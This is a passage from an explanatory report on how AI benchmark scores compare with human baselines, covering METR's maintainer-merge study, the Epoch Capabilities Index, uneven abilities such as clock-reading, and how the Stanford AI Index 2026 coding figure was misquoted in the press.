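METR's figures imply that the five AI models passed the automated tests on an average of about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged their solutions to about 23%. Dividing 23% by 68% gives about 34% of the human standard, which is 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

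The human reference is based on only 47 changes, and METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty from this small sample. A 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Its direction is certain despite this range of sizes.

The reasons for rejection explain the gap. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the automated tests should have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Automated tests don't check for that, but it matters to the people who maintain the code.

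The human line also depends on the standard used. The original human fixes pass the automated tests 100% of the time, but maintainers accept only 68% of them. A chart of the share of changes maintainers accept would show lower scores for both AI systems and people.

The study compared AI systems and people on unequal terms. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Maintainers may also have recognized human changes that were already part of their projects. Both differences favor the human changes, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI systems. METR doesn't claim that the systems were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

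METR found weaker evidence about the trend. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR used only models that were the best at the time of their release. A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, reanalyzed METR's merge rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that AI programming had not improved for over a year. A few models are far too little data for that conclusion, and newer systems have since made clear progress.

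### How the objections stand now

We accept human scores even though people practice on old exam papers, guess from the wording of a question and remember answers they have seen, so it may seem unfair to discount AI scores for the same reasons. This argument is largely right about practice on similar questions, since people also learn skills from examples. It fails when the test questions themselves have leaked. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, which would invalidate their grades.

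The reply to the objection about shortcuts depends on whether people and systems use the same ones. On MNLI they apparently don't, because models still correctly label items that many human readers can't, so equal scores can reflect different skills. The objection remains a good one against the older language lines on the chart, but it is no longer evidence that leading systems can't draw the inferences.

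Fresh tests, such as the new cue-free inference items and the unpublished ARC-AGI tasks, have often confirmed the gains. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared people and models on a new test of detective reasoning. GPT-5 scored 2.10, and the human average was 1.43. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5 is in the top 5%. GPT-4o scored 1.10, around the 15th percentile, so the test also separated older models from newer ones.

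Many recent gains are also larger than the measured effects of contamination can explain. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%. Contamination is still a serious objection when a model only narrowly beats the human score, or when a test is built from public material, as SWE-bench Verified is.

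Progress in closing the gap between coding tests and coding work is harder to judge. In June 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainers would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers designed, with automated tests for correctness and an AI grader for qualities such as readability.

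One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but if anyone later changed where the function sends its text, the two parts of the warning would end up in different places.

On FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Systems are therefore improving by the stricter standard too. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses only automated tests, the same two models scored 69.2% and 80.3%. Much of the gap between the benchmarks arises because FrontierCode's tasks were chosen to be especially hard, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much code maintainers would reject.

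OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because incomplete fixes can pass. By that estimate, a system that scores 80.3% got at least 10 of those percentage points from broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

Evidence from actual work has become more favorable to AI systems. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up. METR now considers the method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, which probably made the measured speed-up too small.

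Mitchell's point about validity therefore still holds in a narrower form. Coding systems have become more useful as their scores have risen, but the scores don't measure what share of the work a system can do. METR hasn't published a maintainer review of the models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to them. The objection to the names on the chart holds however good the systems are, because a perfect score on HellaSwag would still be a score for choosing the right ending.

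## Whether many lines together show general capability

A dozen lines on the chart, for tasks as different as transcribing speech and solving school mathematics problems, rise toward the human line, and most cross it. Each test has flaws, but unrelated flaws would be unlikely to push all the scores up together. Many readers therefore take the whole chart to mean that AI is nearing or passing people in general capability.

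### The argument from a common factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this pattern with a common factor, a general ability that contributes to performance on every test. Similarly, an AI model that beats another on science questions usually beats it on mathematics and programming too. If a common factor also explains the models' scores, the crossings on the chart are repeated measurements of the same rise in general ability, and errors specific to each test partly cancel out.

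Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes an index based on this idea, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability instead of particular skills. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It relates scores on different benchmarks, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

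### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

The method gives each model a capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As capability increases, the predicted score rises from near 0% toward 100% along an S-shaped curve. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around the midpoint.

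A small invented example shows how the method links models that took different tests. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a test:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

1. Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The starting number is arbitrary, so call both 120.
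2. Model B scored 88% on the easy test. The formula gives a distance of about 20, which puts B at 140.
3. Model B scored 27% on the hard test, which is a distance of about −10. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 150.
4. Model C scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 150.

Model C is therefore 30 points above model A, although they have no test in common. The method also predicts the missing scores: about 5% for A on the hard test and 95% for C on the easy one. The comparison requires model B, which links the two tests because it took both.

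With real data, the slopes are unknown and the scores aren't perfectly consistent, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

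Only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its data from September 1, 2026, GPT-4 scores about 126. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scores about 162, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Several other models fall within that interval, so their exact order is uncertain.

The slopes help explain why some lines on the human-performance chart are so steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the first version of ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

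| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024. At that rate, scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. One steady rise in capability can therefore produce a steep line on one test and a gentler line on another. Models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year, so the index also suggests that progress sped up. This evidence doesn't depend on the slope of any single test.

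### How much one number explains

A single capability value fits most of the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models (R² = 0.81). But Ho and colleagues fitted the method to these same scores, and matching them is easier than predicting new ones.

Ho and colleagues also tried a harder check, using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They worked out the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. Combining tests does seem to capture something that carries over to other measurements.

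One number describes a model's overall level but misses its specialties. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second pattern in nearly the same data. The pattern, which he named "Claudiness," is strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

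A common factor could also have several causes. Children's reading and running both improve between the ages of five and fifteen, so the two scores correlate strongly across that range, even though running doesn't improve reading. AI models released in 2026 have had more computing power and more training than those of 2023, including training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, all of which would make scores rise together. Gains from better reasoning should extend to tasks nobody has tested, more so than gains from practice on many kinds of test question.

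### Human groups on the same scale

The index has no human line. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added one in a post that extends the Rosetta Stone method. The lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups of people, and estimated each group's capability with the formula used for models. This version uses the paper's original units, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 2.54 and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is at 2.81.

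| Group | Capability | Human scores behind the estimate | When models cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | Not yet crossed in the data |
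| Top performers | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% | Forecast for October 2027 |

The Lab warns that most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with very different participants, time limits and tools. Several of those scores are weak. The expert score on MMLU is an estimate for a hypothetical team, and the experts' other two scores both come from GPQA Diamond. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is lower than random guessing would score, because of how the benchmark's makers selected the questions.

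The two MATH scores each come from a single student in the original study. Its problems covered all levels of difficulty, but the Lab applied the scores to level 5, the hardest. This probably overstates how well the students would have done at that level, so it would tend to delay a crossing.

The forecast for top performers has a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which looks too narrow. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year over their whole study period. At that rate, a model starting from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 would reach the target of 4.53 in autumn 2028. At the faster rate of 0.69 units a year from spring 2024 onward, it would get there in early 2028. The two versions of the scale may not match exactly. The target is also based on two human scores, a weakness the interval can't make up for.

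The choice of tests matters even more than the quality of the human scores. The Lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including common-sense and visual tests, because people find them easy and models have found them hard. With those eight included, average people ranked above skilled generalists and domain experts. Researchers had mostly given average people the common-sense tests, on which they did well, and generalists difficult science questions.

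The Lab attributes this absurd result to missing data. When it filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, who still ranked higher than they should. Missing data are only part of the problem, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and models. A person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about a scene, but a model may solve the chemistry problem and get the scene question wrong. The Lab acknowledges this and limits its crossings to technical and scientific tests, but a reader who sees only "average people, late 2022" will miss that limit.

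A commenter on the post objected that the crossings clearly couldn't be true in general, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that it had compared accuracy on closed-ended questions, and that matching experts on those doesn't mean a model can replace them at work. Both are right, because the crossings reasonably summarize how models did on a set of technical exams, but the names of the groups suggest a much broader comparison.

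### Why more tests may not add up to everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument against treating many lines together as evidence of general capability. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and a final door marked "everything else" leads outside.

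Researchers had treated ImageNet and GLUE as measures of progress toward general vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues objected that any dataset is finite and made by particular people for particular purposes. A survey of a thousand voters can represent a country because the pollster can sample systematically from a known population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up general intelligence, so twelve benchmarks, or 41, aren't a sample of it in that sense, and adding more wouldn't make them one.

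IQ tests are finite too, yet they predict results at school and work. Whether a set of tests can stand for something broader is an empirical question that depends on how well its scores predict performance elsewhere. Psychologists have spent a century gathering such evidence for people. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* notes that AI benchmarks often lack "formal notions of validity, reliability, or calibration", and recommends methods from psychology. The ECI uses one of these methods, item response theory, but applies it to average scores on whole tests instead of answers to single questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index.

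Most tasks on the human-performance chart also take a person only seconds or minutes, and a program can mark them against an answer key or by running the code. Such tasks are easy to test in large numbers, and developers can use similar ones for training. The chart has almost no work that takes months or whose quality people would dispute. The index is also biased toward short, easily marked tasks. Ho and colleagues say that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI includes only tests with scores between 0 and 1, which rules out rankings such as WebDev Arena.

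If all the tests favor the same kind of task, averaging them won't remove the bias. Averaging can even make the result look more reliable, because tests that leave out the same tasks will agree with one another.

Some tests now use longer tasks, and models are improving on those too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes per task. The bias toward short tasks is a good objection to the chart, but it doesn't show that AI can do only short tasks.

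### Uneven ability

If AI were approaching general human capability, the tasks that nearly everyone finds easy should be among the first that models master. ClockBench tests one such task, reading analog clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes the original version, for which Alek Safar drew 180 new clocks and wrote 720 questions. Five people and eleven models took the test. The typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model.

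| Date | Best model's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High) | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol Max) | 90.7% |

*AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) summarizes the March figures from Stanford's AI Index, and *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the September figures. The human lead shrank from 76 points to 24 in a year, so the March score is already out of date as a measure of current AI.

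Illingworth suggests that the gap narrowed because clock faces have right answers and developers can produce as many labeled examples as they need. If so, ClockBench illustrates a wider problem with the common-factor argument. Once someone measures a weakness, developers can train on it and its line rises with the others, but the chart omits weaknesses that nobody has measured.

A newer test shows a larger gap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about things people infer from an image or video at a glance. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars, and another is why someone stops running after a bus. The questions require no specialist knowledge. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, got 53.6%. Without the images and videos, its score fell to 6.6%, so guessing from the wording explains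 little of the result.

Guo and colleagues chose their questions in a way that raised the human score. They began with 3,466 and kept only those where three further reviewers agreed on the answer, which removed most of the questions people would dispute. But participants still got 85.7% right on the 63 questions where they felt unsure, and a selection effect of a few points wouldn't close a gap of nearly 40.

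The same model, GPT-6 Astra, beat the human median on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that once it understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions is a good candidate for general ability, so a reader who saw only that result could easily conclude that the model had caught up with people. Its results on the visual questions alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

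We can also use the visual test to check the common factor, because 13 of its models appear in Epoch AI's September list. Across those 13, the correlation between the index and the visual score is only about 0.14. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157 on the index, scored 39.8% on the visual test, while Claude Opus 5, at about 162, scored 30.5%. OpenAI's three models rank in the same order on both measures. The 13 models cover only about eight points of the index, and the correlation would probably be much higher over a wider range. Still, among recent models, the index is a poor predictor of scores on this test.

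Average scores can also hide inconsistency, because a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong on a second attempt. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models can answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

### Results outside benchmarks

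Mathematics provides the clearest evidence from outside the tests. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

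These results answer several of the doubts about benchmark scores. No model could have memorized the solutions, since nobody had one, and the results did not rely on a faulty answer key or a weak group of test-takers. This makes it much harder to argue that high scores in mathematics come mainly from leaked questions or practice on similar ones. The results are also consistent with the benchmark scores. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath. In four and a half hours, the human teams in the Policy Lab's data had together solved 35% of the problems they were given.

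Famous proofs by AI are weaker evidence for how it compares with people in general. Mathematics is already well represented among benchmarks and, like other benchmark subjects, is easy to score because experts or software can check whether a proof is correct. The proofs show how far AI has come in such a field, but they are little help in judging how well it does in fields where answers are harder to check, or at tasks like judging a gap between parked cars.

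A single scale can hide large differences between abilities. The Policy Lab expected models to reach the level of top human performers in October 2027. Almost a year before that date, AI had helped solve mathematical problems that no top performer had been able to solve, but the best model was still far behind ordinary people at interpreting a scene.

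## What happens when the chart is quoted

A labeled line on the chart marks human performance. A sentence that quotes one point lacks that line, so the writer has to say whether the percentage is relative to human performance or is the share of problems solved. Stanford HAI omitted this explanation from some of its own texts about the 2026 chart. Several outlets then reported a score of nearly 100% on a hard programming test, although the leading system in the same report had solved about three quarters of the problems.

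### From 76.8% to "near 100%"

In the text accompanying the 2026 chart, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) notes that models are still below the human baseline in software engineering, which is measured by SWE-bench Verified. The next sentence gives the improvement as "approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", without repeating that these are percentages of a human score.

The same chapter later gives raw scores. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8% of the problems, leaving 116 of the 500 unsolved. Both figures can be right, because 76.8% is close to 100% of human level if people solve only slightly more.

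The list of main findings at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) names the baseline, in the awkward phrase "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". On the web page for the report, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the same finding ends at "near 100% in a single year". The page's text description of the chart mentions the human baseline, but a visitor who reads only the finding can't tell that the figure is relative to it.

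### A baseline without a value

Neither the chapter nor its appendix gives the human score for SWE-bench Verified. Stanford HAI publishes the report's raw data separately, so a reader who needs the number would have to look there.

The obvious candidates for the human baseline don't fit. The original human fixes pass the automated tests 100% of the time, and with that baseline the 76.8% score would plot at about 77%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 software developers helped build the test. Three developers reviewed each problem to check whether the description was clear and the tests were fair, so their reviews don't show what share of the problems a person can solve.

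A reader can estimate the baseline by dividing the raw score by the plotted value. Suppose the 2025 point comes from a raw score of about 76.8%, and "close to 100%" means 95% to 99%. The human baseline would then be between 78% and 81%, and the 2024 point, at 60% of that, would correspond to a raw score of 46% to 49%.

That 2024 score is hard to reconcile with the 71.7% that the previous edition of the report gave for SWE-bench in 2024. If that figure was for the Verified set, it would plot at about 90%, and the rise during 2025 would be about 10 points instead of nearly 40. No human baseline could make 71.7% plot at 60%, because people would have to solve 120% of the problems, so the new chart must use a lower score for 2024. There may be a good reason for this, since the team, according to the appendix, takes scores from leaderboards, papers and company announcements, which can use different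 setups. But the choice of starting point would account for most of the rise in the headline finding.

By contrast, METR stated the human baseline behind its own percentages, so a reader can recover the raw figures.

### Who kept the baseline

Some outlets kept the comparison with people. Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026), written the day the report came out, includes the phrase "of the human baseline". This suggests that the phrase was in the full report from the start, rather than being added later as a correction by Stanford HAI. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* also includes it. When the official Chinese edition came out in September, Mao (2026), in *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》*, reported that leading models were close to 100% of human level.

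The web page gives no human baseline for the coding result, so writers who worked from it had none to include. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* repeats the page's sentence word for word. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* mentions human baselines for science and mathematics, but the next sentence gives the coding result without one. A reader would naturally take the coding figure as the share of problems solved. Stark Insider's *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nearly the same wording.

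Vaughan (2026), in *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI*, a post for teams that use AI coding tools, writes "near 100%" in the text but drops "near" in the title. The baseline is also missing from AI Accelerator Institute's *8 stats that show AI got smarter faster than it got safer*, although the same site included it elsewhere. Readers therefore can't rely on an outlet's general care to tell whether a particular number is complete.

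| Where | Wording | Human comparison stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, chart | Axis: "Performance relative to the human baseline (%)" | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, chapter text | "approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025" | Only in the sentence before |
| Stanford HAI, main findings | "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline" | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, web page | "from 60% to near 100% in a single year" | No |
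| Analytics Drift | "from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline" | Yes |
| AI Accelerator Institute, on evangelism | "from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline" | Yes |
| Mao | Close to 100% of human level (translated) | Yes |
| OODA Loop | "from 60% to near 100% in a single year" | No |
| The Decoder | "from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year" | No |
| Stark Insider | "from 60 to nearly 100 percent" | No |
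| Vaughan, title | "SWE-bench at 100%" | No |
| AI Accelerator Institute, on eight statistics | "SWE-bench near 100%" | No |

A handful of articles can't show how often the press drops a baseline, or how many readers were misled.

### Numbers from two scales in one sentence

The missing words matter most when a writer compares the number with a raw score. In a list of statistics for buyers of AI tools, the AI Accelerator Institute says that "SWE-bench near 100%" and a 56% pass rate on a security test describe the same generation of models. The two numbers seem to be about 44 points apart, but with the raw coding score of 76.8%, the difference is about 21 points. The institute's advice to budget for a security review is still sensible with the smaller gap.

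Keeping the human baseline in a quotation doesn't always prevent confusion. Mao's summary reports that models are near 100% of human level on SWE-bench, then that the success rate of AI agents on real computer tasks rose from 12% to 66%. The SWE-bench figure is relative to human performance, but the 12% and 66% are raw scores from OSWorld. Stanford HAI's list of findings mixes the two scales in the same way.

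For OSWorld, Stanford HAI does give the human score, 72.35%, so a reader can put the two tests on one scale:

| Test | Raw score | Share of human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | "Close to 100%" |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 92% |
| Difference | 10.5 points | About 8 points or less |

Someone who compares "near 100%" with "66%" would conclude that AI is about 34 points better at fixing software than at using a computer. On either scale alone, the difference is at most about 10 points.

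### When raw scores catch up

Raw scores on SWE-bench Verified have since risen considerably. Steel.dev's public leaderboard lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos, though Steel.dev warns that the entries come from different setups. The claim that AI solves nearly all of the test was wrong for 2025 but is now much closer to true, which makes the original mistake harder to notice.

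The leaderboard's own note calls the 93.9% result "near-human", which implies that people score higher. The other source implies a human baseline of 78% to 81%, which would put the same result 16% to 21% above people. Neither source states a human score.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and estimates that 25 to 50 of its 500 problems (5% to 10%) contain errors. A raw score of 100% would therefore raise doubts about how the system had passed the faulty problems.

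### From "some tasks" to "basic tasks"

A quotation can also misrepresent a finding without including any numbers. The first takeaway of the 2024 AI Index was that AI beats humans "on some tasks, but not on all". The journal Nature reported it under a headline that began "AI now beats humans at basic tasks".

The word "basic" doesn't fit a chart that includes MMLU's academic and professional questions. Visual common sense, where systems still trailed people, is much closer to what most readers would call basic. The headline also omits "not on all", so readers can't tell there were exceptions.

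The second half of Nature's headline was a caveat that new benchmarks were needed. Mitchell, who objected to the claim about basic tasks, quoted only the first half in the title of her reply. A reader who knows the headline only from her reply wouldn't know that Nature had also raised a problem with the tests.

The 2026 report also makes a stronger claim in its list of main findings than in the chapter itself. The chapter says that performance on several advanced benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics and MMMU, had "reached or approached" human level. The list says that models "meet or exceed human baselines" in all three areas. The chapter's data contradict this for MMMU, where the best model was only 0.4 points below the human baseline.

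Lynch's (2026) summary on Stanford HAI's website, *Inside the AI Index*, also changed the noun, saying that models meet or exceed "human capabilities" in these areas. A baseline is only one group's score on one test, so the new noun makes the claim much broader.

### TIME's claim about the rate

The title of Henshall's chart in TIME went beyond the chart's data. It stated that AI had surpassed people at a number of tasks and that "the rate at which humans are being surpassed at new tasks is increasing".

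The number of crossings per year depends on which tests the chart makers include. Nine of the twelve tests in the 2023 data came out in 2016 or later; the exceptions are MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet. A chart with this mix will show more crossings in recent years even if systems take equally long to cross each line. To measure the rate properly, a researcher would have to divide each year's crossings by the number of tests that systems had not yet passed.

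The title could also mean that systems now reach the human score sooner after a test comes out. The chart supports that reading, subject to the problems with starting scores and the end of the data. Later results on ARC-AGI showed a real speed-up in 2025 and 2026, so the title's general message has held up better than the argument for it. A narrower title, such as "Systems reached the human score sooner on many newer tests", would have been accurate in 2023.

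### The caveats that survived

Stanford HAI puts a caveat directly before the 2026 chart: the tests cover tasks with structured scoring and may not reflect everything that real use requires. A longer discussion follows a few pages later. It covers these problems:

- Companies disclose less about their models and use nonstandard prompts, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.
- Some models do worse in independent tests than their developers reported.
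- Contamination can inflate scores. Critics accused Meta of tuning versions of its Llama 4 model for a leaderboard and possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed.
- Many widely used benchmarks have poor documentation and no measure of statistical significance.
- A valid high score doesn't always mean that a system is useful in practice.

The chapter also discusses a proposal to test people and AI systems working together, since many real uses involve human supervision.

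The team states in the appendix, more than 300 pages after the chart, that it assumes the scores companies report are accurate. This is practical when compiling hundreds of results, but the chapter cites cases where independent testers got lower scores, so a chart built on company figures may place some points too high.

The caveats that spread furthest were concrete examples of failure. Both Lynch and The Decoder contrast the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AI's trouble reading analog clocks, and Lynch adds the poor results of household robots. The Decoder's article doesn't discuss the reliability of the benchmarks, and Lynch mentions only in general terms that the ability to measure AI is advancing more slowly than AI. Ease of explanation probably accounts for much of this pattern, since a reporter can say in one good sentence that a model can't read a clock but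 needs a paragraph to explain a difference in test setup.

Vague caveats do little to protect readers from a wrong number. The AI Accelerator Institute advises treating benchmark scores as "a single input among several", then gives a wrong one, "SWE-bench near 100%", in the next sentence.

### Wording for policymakers

These details matter for policy because Stanford HAI writes the AI Index partly for policymakers and says that governments rely on it. An official who reads that AI solves nearly all of a set of real software problems might expect companies to need far fewer programmers. The same official might be more cautious after reading that the score was 76.8%, especially if the report also explained that the test leaves out much of a programmer's job.

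The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written partly for policymakers, describes progress in another way. According to its overview of changes since the previous edition, new reasoning systems show "particularly improved performance in mathematics, coding, and science". It adds that AI agents have become more capable and reliable but still make basic errors that limit their usefulness in many settings.

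That passage compares new systems only with older ones, so it doesn't depend on a human baseline. But a policymaker can't learn from it how large the improvement was, or whether a system can match a person at a given task. A human comparison can show whether a system matches a person, at least for the tasks on the test, as long as the writer states whose score it uses.

### How to quote a point

A complete quotation needs six pieces of information:

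1. **The test.** Give its name and what it asks people or systems to do. "Fixing 500 problems from public software projects" is more accurate than "coding".
2. **The raw score.** Look for it in the chapter or on the leaderboard, because the chart may show only a converted value. If you use the converted value, put "of the human baseline" directly after the number.
3. **The human baseline.** Give the value. If the source doesn't state it, say so and quote only the raw score.
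4. **The people.** Say whether they were experts, students or crowdworkers, and whether the figure is an average, a best score or an estimate.
5. **The date.** Give the date of the result as well as the edition of the report. Stanford HAI also revises its text. An early copy of the 2026 chapter gave the best clock-reading score as 50.1% in its highlights and 50.6% in the main text. A later copy has 50.6% in both places, but the report's list of main findings still has 50.1%.
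6. **The setup.** Name the software around the model and who ran the test. The 2026 chapter gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 77% on SWE-bench Verified in its timeline of releases, but 71.4% in a comparison where every model used the same software. Testers may also leave out problems that don't run reliably. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

For GPQA Diamond, all six fit into two sentences: "In 2025, the best AI model answered 93.0% of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, according to average scores published by Epoch AI. The experts who checked the questions had or were pursuing PhDs in the field, and they scored 81.2%."

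An accurate description of the SWE-bench Verified result can't compare the leading model's score with a human score: "In February 2026, the leading AI model solved 76.8% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified when every model was run with the same software. Stanford HAI reports that the best score of 2025 was close to 100% of a human baseline, but doesn't give that baseline."

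## How to draw a chart that misleads less

A writer who wants to quote a chart fully has to look up much of the necessary information, such as the raw score and whose performance the human line represents. The chart maker could print these details on the chart. Each detail takes up space and makes the chart slower to read, so which ones to include depends on the question the chart is meant to answer.

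### One panel or many

Chart makers can avoid converting scores by giving each test its own small panel, with raw scores on the vertical axis. Switchboard's panel would show the percentage of wrong words, and SQuAD's would show F1. Readers would see that systems started at 71.5 on SuperGLUE and at 6.9 on MATH, which the gap scale hides.

Separate panels make tests harder to compare. Kiela's team wanted to show that newer tests lose their usefulness sooner, and a reader can see that much more easily when all the lines share a panel. A shared scale therefore suits that one message, while separate panels suit most other purposes. (An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 tests, is another kind of chart, but it has no human line.)

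### A band for people, error bars for systems

Two groups of experts scored 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond. A chart can show both results as a band, so that the crossing spans about three months in late 2024 instead of falling on a single date. On MMLU, a band from the crowdworkers' 34.5% to the expert estimate of 89.8% would cover more than half the panel, so two labeled lines would work better.

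A band has no standard meaning, so the caption has to explain it. The GPQA band runs from one group's average score to another's, but readers could take it for a margin of error or for the range of individual scores.

The human scores must also come from the same questions as the systems' scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, gives 65% as the expert score on the 198 Diamond questions, but that figure comes from the full GPQA set. On the ratio scale, the page's top score of 96.3% is 119% of the 81.2% baseline but 148% of the 65% one.

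Error bars show how much a system's score could vary by chance. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards include them, and give the usual formula for the standard error:

√(s(1 − s) / n)

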